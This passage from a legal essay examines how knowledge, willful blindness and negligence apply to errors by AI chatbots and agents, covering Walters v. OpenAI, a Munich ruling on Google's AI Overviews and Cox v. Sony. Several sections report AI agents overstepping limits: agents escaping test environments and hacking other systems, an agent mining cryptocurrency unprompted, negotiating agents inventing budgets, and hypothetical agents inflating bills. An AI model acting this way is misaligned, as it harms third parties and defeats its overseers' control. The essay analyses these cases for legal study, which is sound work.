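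Requiring suspicion would close much of that gap. A company would face an accusation of willful blindness only if it received a warning, or had some other reason to think the fact highly probable, and then avoided confirming it. Owning a powerful search tool would not be enough. Good monitoring produces more warnings, so companies would still have some disincentive to monitor, but a company that follows up on its warnings has a good answer to the accusation.

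Courts can reduce the disincentive further by being lenient with those who report what they find. Reporting now carries a risk. When a lawyer told the US District Court for the District of Delaware that his use of AI had put errors in a brief, the court ordered him to explain why it should not sanction him. Rewarding disclosure is better than rewarding the written policy and training that saved Rollo's firm, because a company can have both without ever catching a mistake.

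## What developers know about errors and about reliance

A developer usually knows better than any user how often its AI system is wrong, but it knows much less about any particular answer. The engineer could have opened the third laboratory record before she signed, whereas nobody at the company that built her tool ever saw that record.

Suppose a developer's system answers ten million questions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong. The developer can be sure that the system will give about 10,000 false answers tomorrow, but has good reason to think that any one answer picked at random is true. Even if a better model cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the developer can still expect 10,000 false answers a day if use grows tenfold, though each user has less reason to doubt the answer she gets.

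A rule that requires knowledge of one particular falsehood will therefore rarely apply to a developer. Willful blindness does not help a prosecutor, because it requires a high probability and a 0.1% chance is far below that. A prosecutor could try to rely on the whole batch, as with the engineer who vouched for 20 unchecked answers, but developers do not normally vouch for every answer their systems give.

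Most legal claims against developers concern how they built, tested and sold their systems. Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a law firm's complaint for a California court, is typical. It alleges negligence, negligent entrustment (carelessly supplying something to a person likely to misuse it), defective design and failure to warn. None of these claims requires proof that OpenAI knew a particular output was false.

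| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the developer |
|---|---|
| Defamation of a public figure | It knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was |
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable developer would |
| Negligent misrepresentation | It carelessly supplied false information for someone's guidance, and that person justifiably relied on it |
| Failure to warn | It gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or should have known about |
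| Design defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer design was feasible |

The last two claims are easiest to bring if a chatbot counts as a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that well-developed product liability law would then apply, including the strict liability that most American states recognise.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

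Defamation is the clearest test of a developer's state of mind, because American law requires some fault about the truth of the statement itself. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, on whose board he sat. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). When he gave it a link to the complaint, it invented a summary. ABA Journal reported that ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host whom the real complaint did not mention, as "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation.

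Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company without a trial on 19 May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had not shown that he was entitled to any damages.

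On negligence, Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew ChatGPT would hallucinate. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's reply that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because no amount of care would protect a developer from liability for a mistake.

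She was right to reject that argument, because a developer can know that some errors will remain without being reasonably able to prevent them. A plaintiff might do better with the narrower argument that the developer failed to take a specific precaution. For example, the developer might have known that its chatbot tended to invent summaries of web pages it could not open, and could have made it refuse with little effort.

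Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes the test as requiring clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information. Every developer of a language model would meet the second condition if it applied to the model's output as a whole, but nobody at OpenAI would meet it if it applied only to what ChatGPT told Riehl, because nobody there had seen that output.

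OpenAI's lawyers did not distinguish between these readings. Gibson Dunn (2025), which represented the company, wrote that there was no evidence OpenAI "knew or recklessly disregarded the risk the user would receive false output". But OpenAI knew of that risk, because it warned users about it. Walters lacked evidence that the company had disregarded the risk, or that anyone there had doubted this particular statement.

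Cason relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations. OpenAI's expert called those efforts industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut that claim. Goldman reads her as implying that such efforts always rule out actual malice. That would be too generous, because a developer could work hard to reduce errors in general and still keep repeating one falsehood after someone proved it false. Goldman also points out that OpenAI, as the biggest company in the field, largely sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. Smaller developers could find that standard hard to meet.

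The decision is a limited guide to other cases because Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damage, and the only reader knew enough to distrust what he read. A case in which a reader believed a false accusation and acted on it would be harder to decide.

### Why "users should check" failed in Munich

A year later, a German court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that accompany its search results. In January 2026, searches combining the name of the publisher Verlagshaus24 with the German word for "scam" produced summaries saying there was cause for concern. One began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The summaries also described how the supposed scam worked and what victims should do.

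The summaries had mixed up the publisher with other companies. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), none of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the article cited first did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary, which had joined the case. The judges held that the summaries were Google's own statements because its system had evaluated other people's pages, combined them in new wording, and added claims that appeared on none of them. They ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

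The judges did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew, because the German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), states that a person who causes this kind of interference can face an injunction regardless of fault. A claim for damages, by contrast, generally requires intent or negligence under German law. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and sees the court's theory of liability as the novel part.

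Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they should not blindly trust AI-generated information. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker does not usually escape liability for a false statement just because the audience could have checked it. They compared the AI summary to a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete claim that a passer-by can understand without opening the paper, the publisher can be liable for it whatever the article inside adds.

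The summaries gave a complete answer with no indication that it might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. They also worried about leaving the publisher without a remedy, since it could not sue the linked websites for an accusation that none of them had made.

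*Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) quotes a warning on Google's results: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". A prominent warning of that kind would weaken the court's point that users had no reason to check, but it would not affect the court's other points, that the accusation was false and that the publisher had nobody else to sue.

The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Cason considered a reader who had received repeated warnings and already distrusted ChatGPT, while the Munich judges considered the ordinary search engine user. Georgia law also required fault, which the German injunction did not.

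Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims because users understand that the summaries draw on other people's websites and the search engine only provides the technical framework. Grünecker thinks this view is closer to how AI-assisted search works in practice. That may be true when a summary accurately repeats a website's claim, but the court's reasoning is much less convincing when a summary contains an accusation that appears on no website, because the accusation can't then be attributed to anyone else.

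Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Security Management (2026). It also told The Decoder that its summaries are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but according to the court's findings, the summaries in this case did not.

### What a disclaimer proves

A disclaimer telling users to verify the output makes it harder for a user who didn't check it to blame the developer. It also shows that the developer expected errors. This is a minor admission, since everyone in the industry expects them, but it makes it difficult for the developer to argue that a false answer was unforeseeable.

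The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the approach in *Walters* as good policy. Giving developers credit for warning users and reducing errors encourages them to do both, and journalists have a reason to check a chatbot's claims before printing them. If a newspaper publishes a chatbot's libel, the victim is more likely to win against the newspaper than against the developer.

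A disclaimer can be a fair way to divide responsibility between a developer and a user, and it works well when the user is a journalist whose employer can pay damages. It works poorly when the person harmed never used the system. For example, an employer who reads a false accusation about a job applicant may hire someone else. The applicant has seen no warning, agreed to no terms and may never learn why she was rejected.

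Even between developer and user, a warning may be an inadequate precaution. Suppose a million people a day each receive three citations with a warning to check them, and each check takes two minutes. If everyone obeyed the warning, they would spend 100,000 hours a day checking. If the developer could look up each citation automatically before displaying it, at a tenth of a cent per lookup, this would cost $3,000 a day. The lookup would catch only citations to sources that do not exist, so users would still have to read the real sources. But a developer that knew about the problem and chose the warning over the lookup would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care.

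Similarly, under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of U.S. product liability law, a reasonable safer design is generally preferable to a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place.

Advertising can also undercut a disclaimer. A developer that promises accuracy in its marketing encourages users to rely on its product, even if its terms disclaim accuracy and warn against relying on it. The lawyer in *Flowz Digital* quoted LexisNexis's marketing in his defence.

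Boyd imagines asking a friend for directions to a restaurant. The friend gives them confidently, adds "I'm only human, and none of us are perfect", and sends him the wrong way. Boyd thinks the friend still owes him an apology, which seems right. It would be different if the friend had said he was unsure about the last turn, because Boyd would then have known what to check.

### Generated text that looks like a source

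Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, bases a test of liability on how an AI system's interface presents its answers. Yao draws on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others, who lose money by justifiably relying on it. Besides whether the answer was false, a court must consider whether the developer was careful and whether the user had good reason to trust the answer, and the interface affects both.

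In Yao's version of *Mata v. Avianca*, the developer may be liable if its interface presented the invented cases as retrieved authorities, with no sources, no sign of uncertainty and no prompt to verify them. If the developer labelled the cases as unverified generated text and told the lawyer to check them in a legal database, the lawyer is mainly to blame. Yao compares this to prescription drugs, where a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient. But a warning to a professional is adequate only if it gives her the information she needs to judge the advice.

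This test is useful mainly because it depends on something the developer knows. No employee can read ten million answers a day, but employees decide what a citation mark means and when it appears. If they attach a mark meaning "retrieved from this source" to text that they know the model produced without retrieving anything, the mark is false even if the text is true. They are then in much the same position as Peter LoDuca in *Mata*, who signed a certification of an inquiry that he knew he had not made.

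The Munich summaries would do badly on Yao's test, since they cited an article that did not mention the publisher. A developer can measure how often this happens by comparing each claim in a sample of summaries with the page it cites.

Yao's argument about hidden uncertainty is weaker. It treats an interface that shows a wrong answer without confidence scores or sources as functionally a misrepresentation. But omitting a score is not the same as giving a false source, and there may be no useful score to show. A model's confidence score can be as high for an invented case as for a real one. If the interface displays "90% confident" beside answers that are right only 60% of the time, showing the score is worse than showing none. Developers should disclose uncertainty that they can measure reliably, but a court should not assume that every wrong answer involved uncertainty that the interface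 hid.

The test also gives little protection to people like Walters. Negligent misrepresentation protects people who rely on false information, but Walters was only the subject of it. Riehl was the one person who might have relied on the information, and he didn't rely on it.

### When a developer chooses not to know

A developer can be willfully blind about its system even if it knows nothing about a particular answer. Suppose a company advertises that its legal research tool never invents cases. In one week, 40 customers report cases that the tool invented. The product manager thinks the advertisement is almost certainly false, but she cancels a planned accuracy test because the results would force her to withdraw it. If a fraud claim requires knowledge that the advertisement was false, her conduct fits the *Global-Tech* test. If she had not suspected that the advertisement was false, cancelling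 the test would have been reckless or negligent at most.

Auditing AI-generated billing codes may give a clinic the knowledge that makes it liable, but *Walters* gives developers less reason to fear measuring their systems' errors. Judge Cason held that knowing it can make mistakes does not by itself make a publisher negligent, and OpenAI's best evidence was its work to reduce errors. The risk for a developer is finding a specific fault it could easily fix and not fixing it.

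Complaints can alert a developer to a particular falsehood it would not otherwise know about. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar summary. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The judges found that Google could have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anybody, but had not done so even after the complaints.

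The judges did not consider whether this was willful blindness, and the evidence for it is weak. Sending people to a form is ordinary practice, and someone who asks for more information is not obviously trying to avoid it. Companies also complain about true accusations, and Google pointed to bad customer reviews of the publisher. The evidence would be much stronger if managers had told staff not to open complaints because opening them would oblige the company to act.

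The judges suggested that a developer's duty to check might arise only once somebody has pointed out a problem, though they did not need to decide this, and they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The same rule would be sensible for damages. It would not require a developer to read everything its system generates, but once someone had shown the developer a problematic answer, it could no longer use its ignorance of individual answers as an excuse. A complaint is also evidence about later answers, because the same question may well produce the same falsehood again.

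### Knowing what users do: *Cox v. Sony*

Developers may also learn from complaints what users are doing wrong. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowing about customers' copyright infringement is not enough to make a company liable for contributing to it.

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, an agent for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

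Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, and Cox had done neither. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use.

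This means willful blindness matters little in such cases. If actual knowledge of infringement would not make Cox liable, willful blindness cannot either, because it only substitutes for knowledge. *Global-Tech* is consistent with this, because a patent owner must prove both active inducement and knowledge, and willful blindness replaced only the knowledge.

The ruling's reach beyond copyright is uncertain. Thomas relied heavily on the fact that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and on the limits of the Court's copyright precedents. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, predicts that defendants in trademark cases will try to use the ruling. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, can imagine it appearing in disputes about AI systems that go wrong even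 though no one designed them to.

*Cox* should not help developers much in those disputes if the complaint is about what the system itself produced, because the case concerns responsibility for somebody else's wrong. Walters sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's words, and the Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own. Claims for negligence or defective design do not require intent to harm. The justices also did not decide when a company is vicariously liable for infringement. That liability depends on the company's control over the infringer and its financial benefit, and does not require knowledge.

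Other areas of law may impose liability more readily, even for users' wrongs. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a separate basis for liability. Ochoa explains that a court applying that doctrine can sometimes infer intent from a defendant's knowledge that harm was substantially certain to follow. But both justices thought Cox had not intended to help anyone infringe, so a developer that merely knows some of its millions of users will misbehave would probably not be liable under their approach either.

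Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. A company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, whereas a service provider can learn that a particular customer is breaking the law and stop serving him. Cox could not tell which member of a household had shared a song, but an AI developer that keeps its users' conversations may know who asked for what. After *Cox*, that knowledge alone will not make the developer liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement. It could be decisive in a claim for negligent entrustment, though, which depends on what the supplier knew or should have known about the person it supplied.

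## AI agents that act before anyone can check

Someone who reads an AI system's output can check it before acting on it. That chance disappears when an AI agent acts by itself. If the engineer's firm lets an agent pay its subcontractors, no one might see a payment until it appears on the bank statement.

Willful blindness is hard to apply to an act that hasn't happened yet, because the doctrine concerns facts that already exist, such as the marijuana in Jewell's car. When a manager switches on a payments agent, the wrong payment it will make next Tuesday does not yet exist. The high-probability rule in the *Model Penal Code* covers only existing facts. For future results, the Code requires a person to be aware that the result is practically certain.

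The choices that deserve blame therefore tend to come before or after the act. Beforehand, somebody decided what the agent could do and how people would watch it. A manager who says that nobody could have checked a payment often set the system up that way herself. An agent that can pay only approved accounts cannot send $90,000 to a stranger, however badly it goes wrong. The firm can also require a person to approve large payments before they go out. If the agent makes 10,000 payments a month and 1% of them exceed $20,000, a clerk who approves those has about 100 a month to check.

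The manager's reasons matter, as the engineer's did when she dropped her office's checks. Removing the clerk's approval step to save time is taking a risk, but removing it because the clerk keeps stopping suspicious payments comes close to willful blindness.

### What a sample of 50 payments can find

Suppose each of the 10,000 payments has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the agent makes about ten errors a month. Each error underpays a subcontractor. The finance manager can have a clerk check some payments afterwards for $1 each. If the clerk picks *n* payments at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

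| Payments checked | Cost | Chance of finding an error | Highest error rate consistent with a clean sample, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $50 | 5% | 5.8% |
| 300 | $300 | 26% | 1% |
| 3,000 | $3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

A manager who knows the agent's error rate can be almost certain that it will underpay somebody this month. If she checks only a small sample of its payments, she still knows this but doesn't know who the victims are.

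Checking only 50 payments can make financial sense. If the average shortfall is $300, a random check costs $1 and finds an average of 30 cents in errors, so checking every payment would cost more than it saved. The small sample would still probably reveal a breakdown. If the agent started getting 5% of payments wrong, a sample of 50 would contain an error 92% of the time.

The same sample is negligent if the average shortfall is $5,000, since each $1 check then finds an average of $5 in errors. It can also be negligent when the errors are small, if the manager could easily have chosen better payments to check. Suppose eight of the ten errors involve subcontractors who recently changed banks, and only 200 payments a month go to them. Checking those 200 would cost $200 and find $2,400 in shortfalls. A reasonable manager who had read the old complaints would know to start with those payments.

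Now suppose two subcontractors complain that they were underpaid after changing banks, and the clerk suggests checking the others who changed banks. The manager thinks the agent has almost certainly underpaid some of them too. She tells the clerk to leave them out of the sample, because the firm would have to pay any shortfalls it found. This is willful blindness, because the underpayments have already happened, she believes they did, and she has acted to avoid confirming them.

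The clerk checks 50 payments in every version of the story, so the size of the sample is poor evidence of the manager's state of mind. A court would learn more from who chose the sample, what complaints had arrived and whether the method changed afterwards. It should also consider that the firm saves the cost of checking while the subcontractors are harmed by the errors, which Learned Hand's comparison of costs and harms leaves out.

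### Keeping the benefit afterwards

Once an agent has acted, there is a fact to know, and willful blindness applies normally again. Suppose a clinic's agent bills Medicare in May for treatment that nobody gave, and the clinic finds out in June. The clinic did not knowingly submit a false claim, because its staff did not know in May that the claim was false. But the False Claims Act also covers knowingly avoiding repayment, so keeping the money is a separate wrong. If the clinic's accountant sees receipts jump, believes that the agent has overbilled and tells her staff not to look into it, she is avoiding knowledge of an overpayment the clinic already holds.

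*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, cites a similar rule on corporate crime, under which a company can be at fault for failing to take corrective measures after it discovers an offence. Under ordinary agency law, an employer who learns of an employee's unauthorised deal and keeps the benefit may also become bound by it, as if she had approved it in advance. Courts could reasonably apply the same rule to a deal made by an AI agent. That would settle who is bound by the deal, but not whether the employer intended it when the agent made it, which a prosecutor might need to prove.

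### A fraud that nobody intended

A Mondaq article describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to assign billing codes and send invoices to the government. The hospital instructs it to maximise receipts and not to break the law. After several months, the agent begins assigning codes that inflate the bills. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital did. The hospital would probably also escape conviction, because American courts base a company's intent on that of its employees. Combining what the employees know does not help prosecutors if none of them knows any part of the fraud.

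In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a similar gap. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through online job platforms to do the physical work. Krook concludes that the user, agent and developer are not liable, because the user did not intend a crime, the agent is not a legal person, and the developer did not foresee what happened. The hired workers are liable only if they knew what they were involved in.

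The gap is real, but these examples exaggerate it. A hospital manager whose receipts rise by 30% without any more patients has reason to be suspicious, and from then on she may be reckless or willfully blind. Krook also clears the developer too quickly, because a developer that knows its agent may well break the law can be reckless even if it doesn't foresee a pyramid scheme specifically.

Victims have less of a problem in civil courts, where negligence is often enough for liability. California also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But negligence is not enough for triple damages under the False Claims Act, so if the hospital's managers were merely careless, the government might recover only what it overpaid.

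### Four ways to supply the missing state of mind

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the principle that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. If a billing clerk had inflated the hospital's codes on purpose, she would have committed fraud, and the hospital would have been liable for it. If software had done her job, nobody would have known the codes were inflated.

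Their remedy is to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. The hospital could therefore be liable even if nobody there foresaw the inflated codes, as long as a reasonable hospital would have foreseen them. A reasonable hospital probably would have, after telling an agent to maximise receipts. If no reasonable person could have foreseen the act, the hospital would be liable only where a human would be liable without fault.

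Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that subjective standards protect human liberty, particularly the freedom to speak without fear of liability for an honest mistake, and that a program has no liberty to protect. They are right about the program, but the punishment would fall on the hospital manager, who does have liberty. Their proposal works well for compensation, and the two applications they discuss, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil matters, but extending it to prison sentences would punish carelessness as fraud.

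Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent in law has never depended only on what someone was actually thinking. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies, and enforce contracts against people who appeared serious but say they were joking. Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI agent's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while holding the humans behind it responsible. A court would consider how independently the agent acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was and how risky the setting was.

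The researchers also ran two experiments. In the first, they introduced faults, such as missing software and corrupted files, while an agent tried to build a working web server. The agent never switched to a different goal in 50 trials. It finished most often when all the faults occurred together, because it then abandoned the failing approach and tried a new one. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences and invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

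These results are evidence of what a deployer should expect. A company that has read them cannot easily claim surprise when its negotiating agent lies about a budget. They are weaker evidence about intent, because persistence in building a server is little evidence of whether an agent would break the law, and human negotiators frequently bluff about budgets, often lawfully. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human direction, so the evaluation needs an independent check.

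Some of the factors do not concern intent at all. An agent's persistence may resemble purpose, but counting its opacity as evidence of intent would make an act seem more intentional the less anyone understood it. Opacity is a better reason to make the company that controls the system explain what happened, and Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences when it cannot. Their most convincing argument about acts that nobody foresaw comes from agency law. A business that gives an agent a broad instruction, such as to negotiate the best terms available, takes the risk that the agent will follow the instruction but make a deal the business did not expect. Gervais and Nay accept that a court might treat the same behaviour as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

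*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats the system's traits only as evidence about the people behind it. Its goals are evidence of what its makers and users intended, its predictions are evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were. At the hospital, an investigator would look at the instruction to maximise receipts, any warnings in the agent's logs, and whether anyone had set a limit on changes to codes.

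This approach fits existing law best because it still requires proof of a human's state of mind. It also makes clear that nobody is at fault for an unforeseen act if a reasonable developer could not have predicted it, the system's own records did not flag it and the safeguards were sound.

Mukherjee and Chang move too easily from what a system recorded to what its developer knew. They would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that appears in the system's logs or is reflected in its training data. If nobody opened a log, the most it can establish is that someone should have known about the risk, which is enough for negligence but not for a crime that requires knowledge. The training data argument is too broad, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known danger.

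O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the agent itself without making it a legal person, since an entity can have duties without having rights. They think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. If a rule depends on what the agent knew, a court could treat the agent as knowing any information it received during the task. The court could also read the text in which the agent worked through the problem, although they caution that this text may not reflect how the agent actually reached its answer. Alternatively, legislators could write rules for agents that don't depend on mental states.

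On this view, the hospital's agent breached its duty when it inflated the codes, whether or not anyone foresaw it. But the agent cannot go to prison and has no money to pay a fine, so the proposal depends on further duties for humans. O'Keefe and colleagues list several options: requiring developers to take reasonable care to build agents that follow the law, holding deployers strictly liable if their agents break it, and holding users liable for knowingly using such agents. For high-stakes uses, particularly in government, they would also require agents to pass an evaluation before deployment.

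This would help with the problem of timing, because an agent's tendency to commit fraud may already be a fact before it commits any. If a law prohibited knowingly using an agent that does not follow the law, a manager who thought her agent probably did not, and cancelled the evaluation to avoid finding out, could be willfully blind before the agent did anything wrong. The law would have to define the tendency carefully. The payments agent, for example, underpays about ten subcontractors a month, and it is not obvious whether that means it does not follow the law or is just ordinary, slightly unreliable software.

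| Proposal | Whose state of mind matters | An act that nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Nobody's actual state of mind; the test is reasonable care | Liability if a reasonable person would have foreseen it |
| Gervais and Nay | The agent's apparent intent, attributed to humans; a human's own awareness in criminal law | The business bears the risk if the act falls within a broad instruction |
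| Mukherjee and Chang | The humans', inferred from the system's traits | No fault if reasonable inquiry and the system's records gave no warning and the safeguards were sound |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | The agent's, in a functional sense; a human's under some of the added duties | The agent still breaches its duty; human liability depends on the rule chosen |

For most civil claims, a standard of reasonable care is the best starting point, with the system's records as evidence of what the people in charge could have foreseen. Treating the agent's act as intentional is useful mainly where a rule requires intent and the person harmed would otherwise have no remedy.

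### What prosecutors could charge

Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. In the English case of *Saunders and Archer*, which Krook recounts, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the man of murder but not his wife, because she did not know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and Mukherjee and Chang think the term suits AI systems perfectly.

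Innocent agency works when someone directs an AI agent to commit fraud, though it may hardly be necessary, since a court could treat the software as a tool, like a forger's printing press. It does not fill the gap in the hospital case, because it can convict someone who stayed in the background only if that person is culpable. Saunders had poisoned the apple and meant to kill, whereas the hospital's managers told their agent to obey the law.

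Recklessness is more promising, because a prosecutor can look at the decision to deploy the agent. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence about agents accumulates, deployers in fields such as finance and health care will find it harder to deny being aware of the risk. That is plausible for companies that follow the research, but a small clinic may never have heard of it. If nobody there was aware of the risk, the clinic was at most negligent.

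Gervais and Nay add that failing to stress-test an opaque system when tests are available may support a finding of willful blindness. Like Perrier's argument about companies, this applies only if the person already suspected what the tests would show. But a manager who deploys an untested agent that she suspects will commit fraud is reckless, whether or not she is also willfully blind.

The larger difficulty is that many of the relevant crimes require more than recklessness. Health care fraud, for example, requires knowledge, so a hospital manager who was only reckless has not committed it. The *Model Penal Code* has a general offence of recklessly endangering another person, but it covers only danger of death or serious injury. It might apply to deploying an agent that controls drug pumps, but not one that sends invoices. Gervais and Nay therefore suggest that legislatures consider new offences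 of creating an unjustifiable risk by deploying an inadequately controlled system. They would limit these offences to high-risk settings and rely mainly on civil law.

Prosecutors may also charge the wrong person. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, prosecutors found no grounds for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, since federal investigators had found that the driver was distracted. But the company had decided that one person, sitting for hours in a car that mostly drove itself, was an adequate safeguard. If the engineer's firm had one clerk watch 10,000 payments, it would be similarly easy to blame the clerk for a system she did not design.

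Legislatures could avoid the question of intent by creating offences that require no fault. The Mondaq article points to the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which lets American courts convict executives of food and drug misdemeanours without proof that they knew of the violation. Krook proposes strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge, and separate intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

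No-fault offences are easy to prove, but American courts limit how severely a state can punish someone for another's act if that person wasn't personally to blame. These offences also identify wrongdoers poorly, because a hospital that tested its agent for six months would be as guilty as one that never tested it. Letting defendants avoid conviction by proving that they took reasonable steps would fix this. A 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance, which Ayres and Balkin cite, took that approach to violations of securities law. Such an offence would be close to negligence, except that the defendant would have to prove it was careful. That burden seems fair when the penalty is a fine, since the company has the records, but too harsh when the penalty is prison.

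### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. Each company had both developed and deployed the agents involved, so it could not blame a customer for giving an agent too much power or ignoring a warning. The owners of the hacked systems had not agreed to any terms or seen any disclaimer.

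If no employee intended the break-ins, they fall into the same gap as the hospital's invoices. The main American statute on computer crime punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and an agent is not a person. Willful blindness also fits poorly, because a company that tests an agent is trying to find out what it will do rather than avoid knowing.

The better question is whether the developer put adequate barriers around the tests. Developers test an agent partly to learn how it will behave, so they should plan for bad behaviour. In the web server experiment, the agent often found another way to reach its goal when it met an obstacle. Krook also describes an Alibaba agent that, during training, hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Now that such results have been published, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could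 have foreseen an agent getting past a barrier, but it could still argue that its barriers were reasonable.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, the Commission would not have to prove that anyone meant an agent to escape.

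The companies may have another defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase most naturally describes a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits neither category well. It would be strange for the exemption to depend on whether the developer meant the agent to reach other people's systems, since their owners suffer the same intrusion either way.

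Both companies disclosed these events themselves, and a heavy penalty for a first escape could discourage other developers from doing the same. Blame should depend more on what the company did next. A careful developer would tell the owners of the affected systems, delete anything the agent had taken and strengthen the barriers before testing again. A company that instead ran similar tests behind the same barriers could hardly claim that it didn't foresee another escape.

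## Dividing responsibility among users, deployers and developers

When an AI system causes harm, several people could usually have prevented it, and a court has to decide how much each of them pays. Suppose the engineer's firm runs an AI agent that answers clients' emails. A campsite owner asks whether the bridge on her land can carry her 2,500-kilogram pickup truck. The firm's file gives the limit as 3,000, meaning pounds, but the agent reads the figure as kilograms and tells her to go ahead. The bridge collapses under the truck, and repairs cost $100,000.

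Nobody at the firm saw the answer, because a project manager had approved letting the agent reply on its own. The developer knew from complaints that its model confused pounds with kilograms but had not warned the firm. The owner had driven past a faded sign that showed the limit. Suppose a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the owner, 60% to the firm (including the manager's mistake) and 30% to the developer.

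### Four rules for one false answer

Under comparative fault, each party's payment depends on its share of the blame. In some American states, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays only $30,000 even if the firm is bankrupt and the owner never receives the other $60,000. Other states apply joint liability, which lets her collect the full $90,000 from either defendant. Whichever defendant pays can then try to recover the other's share.

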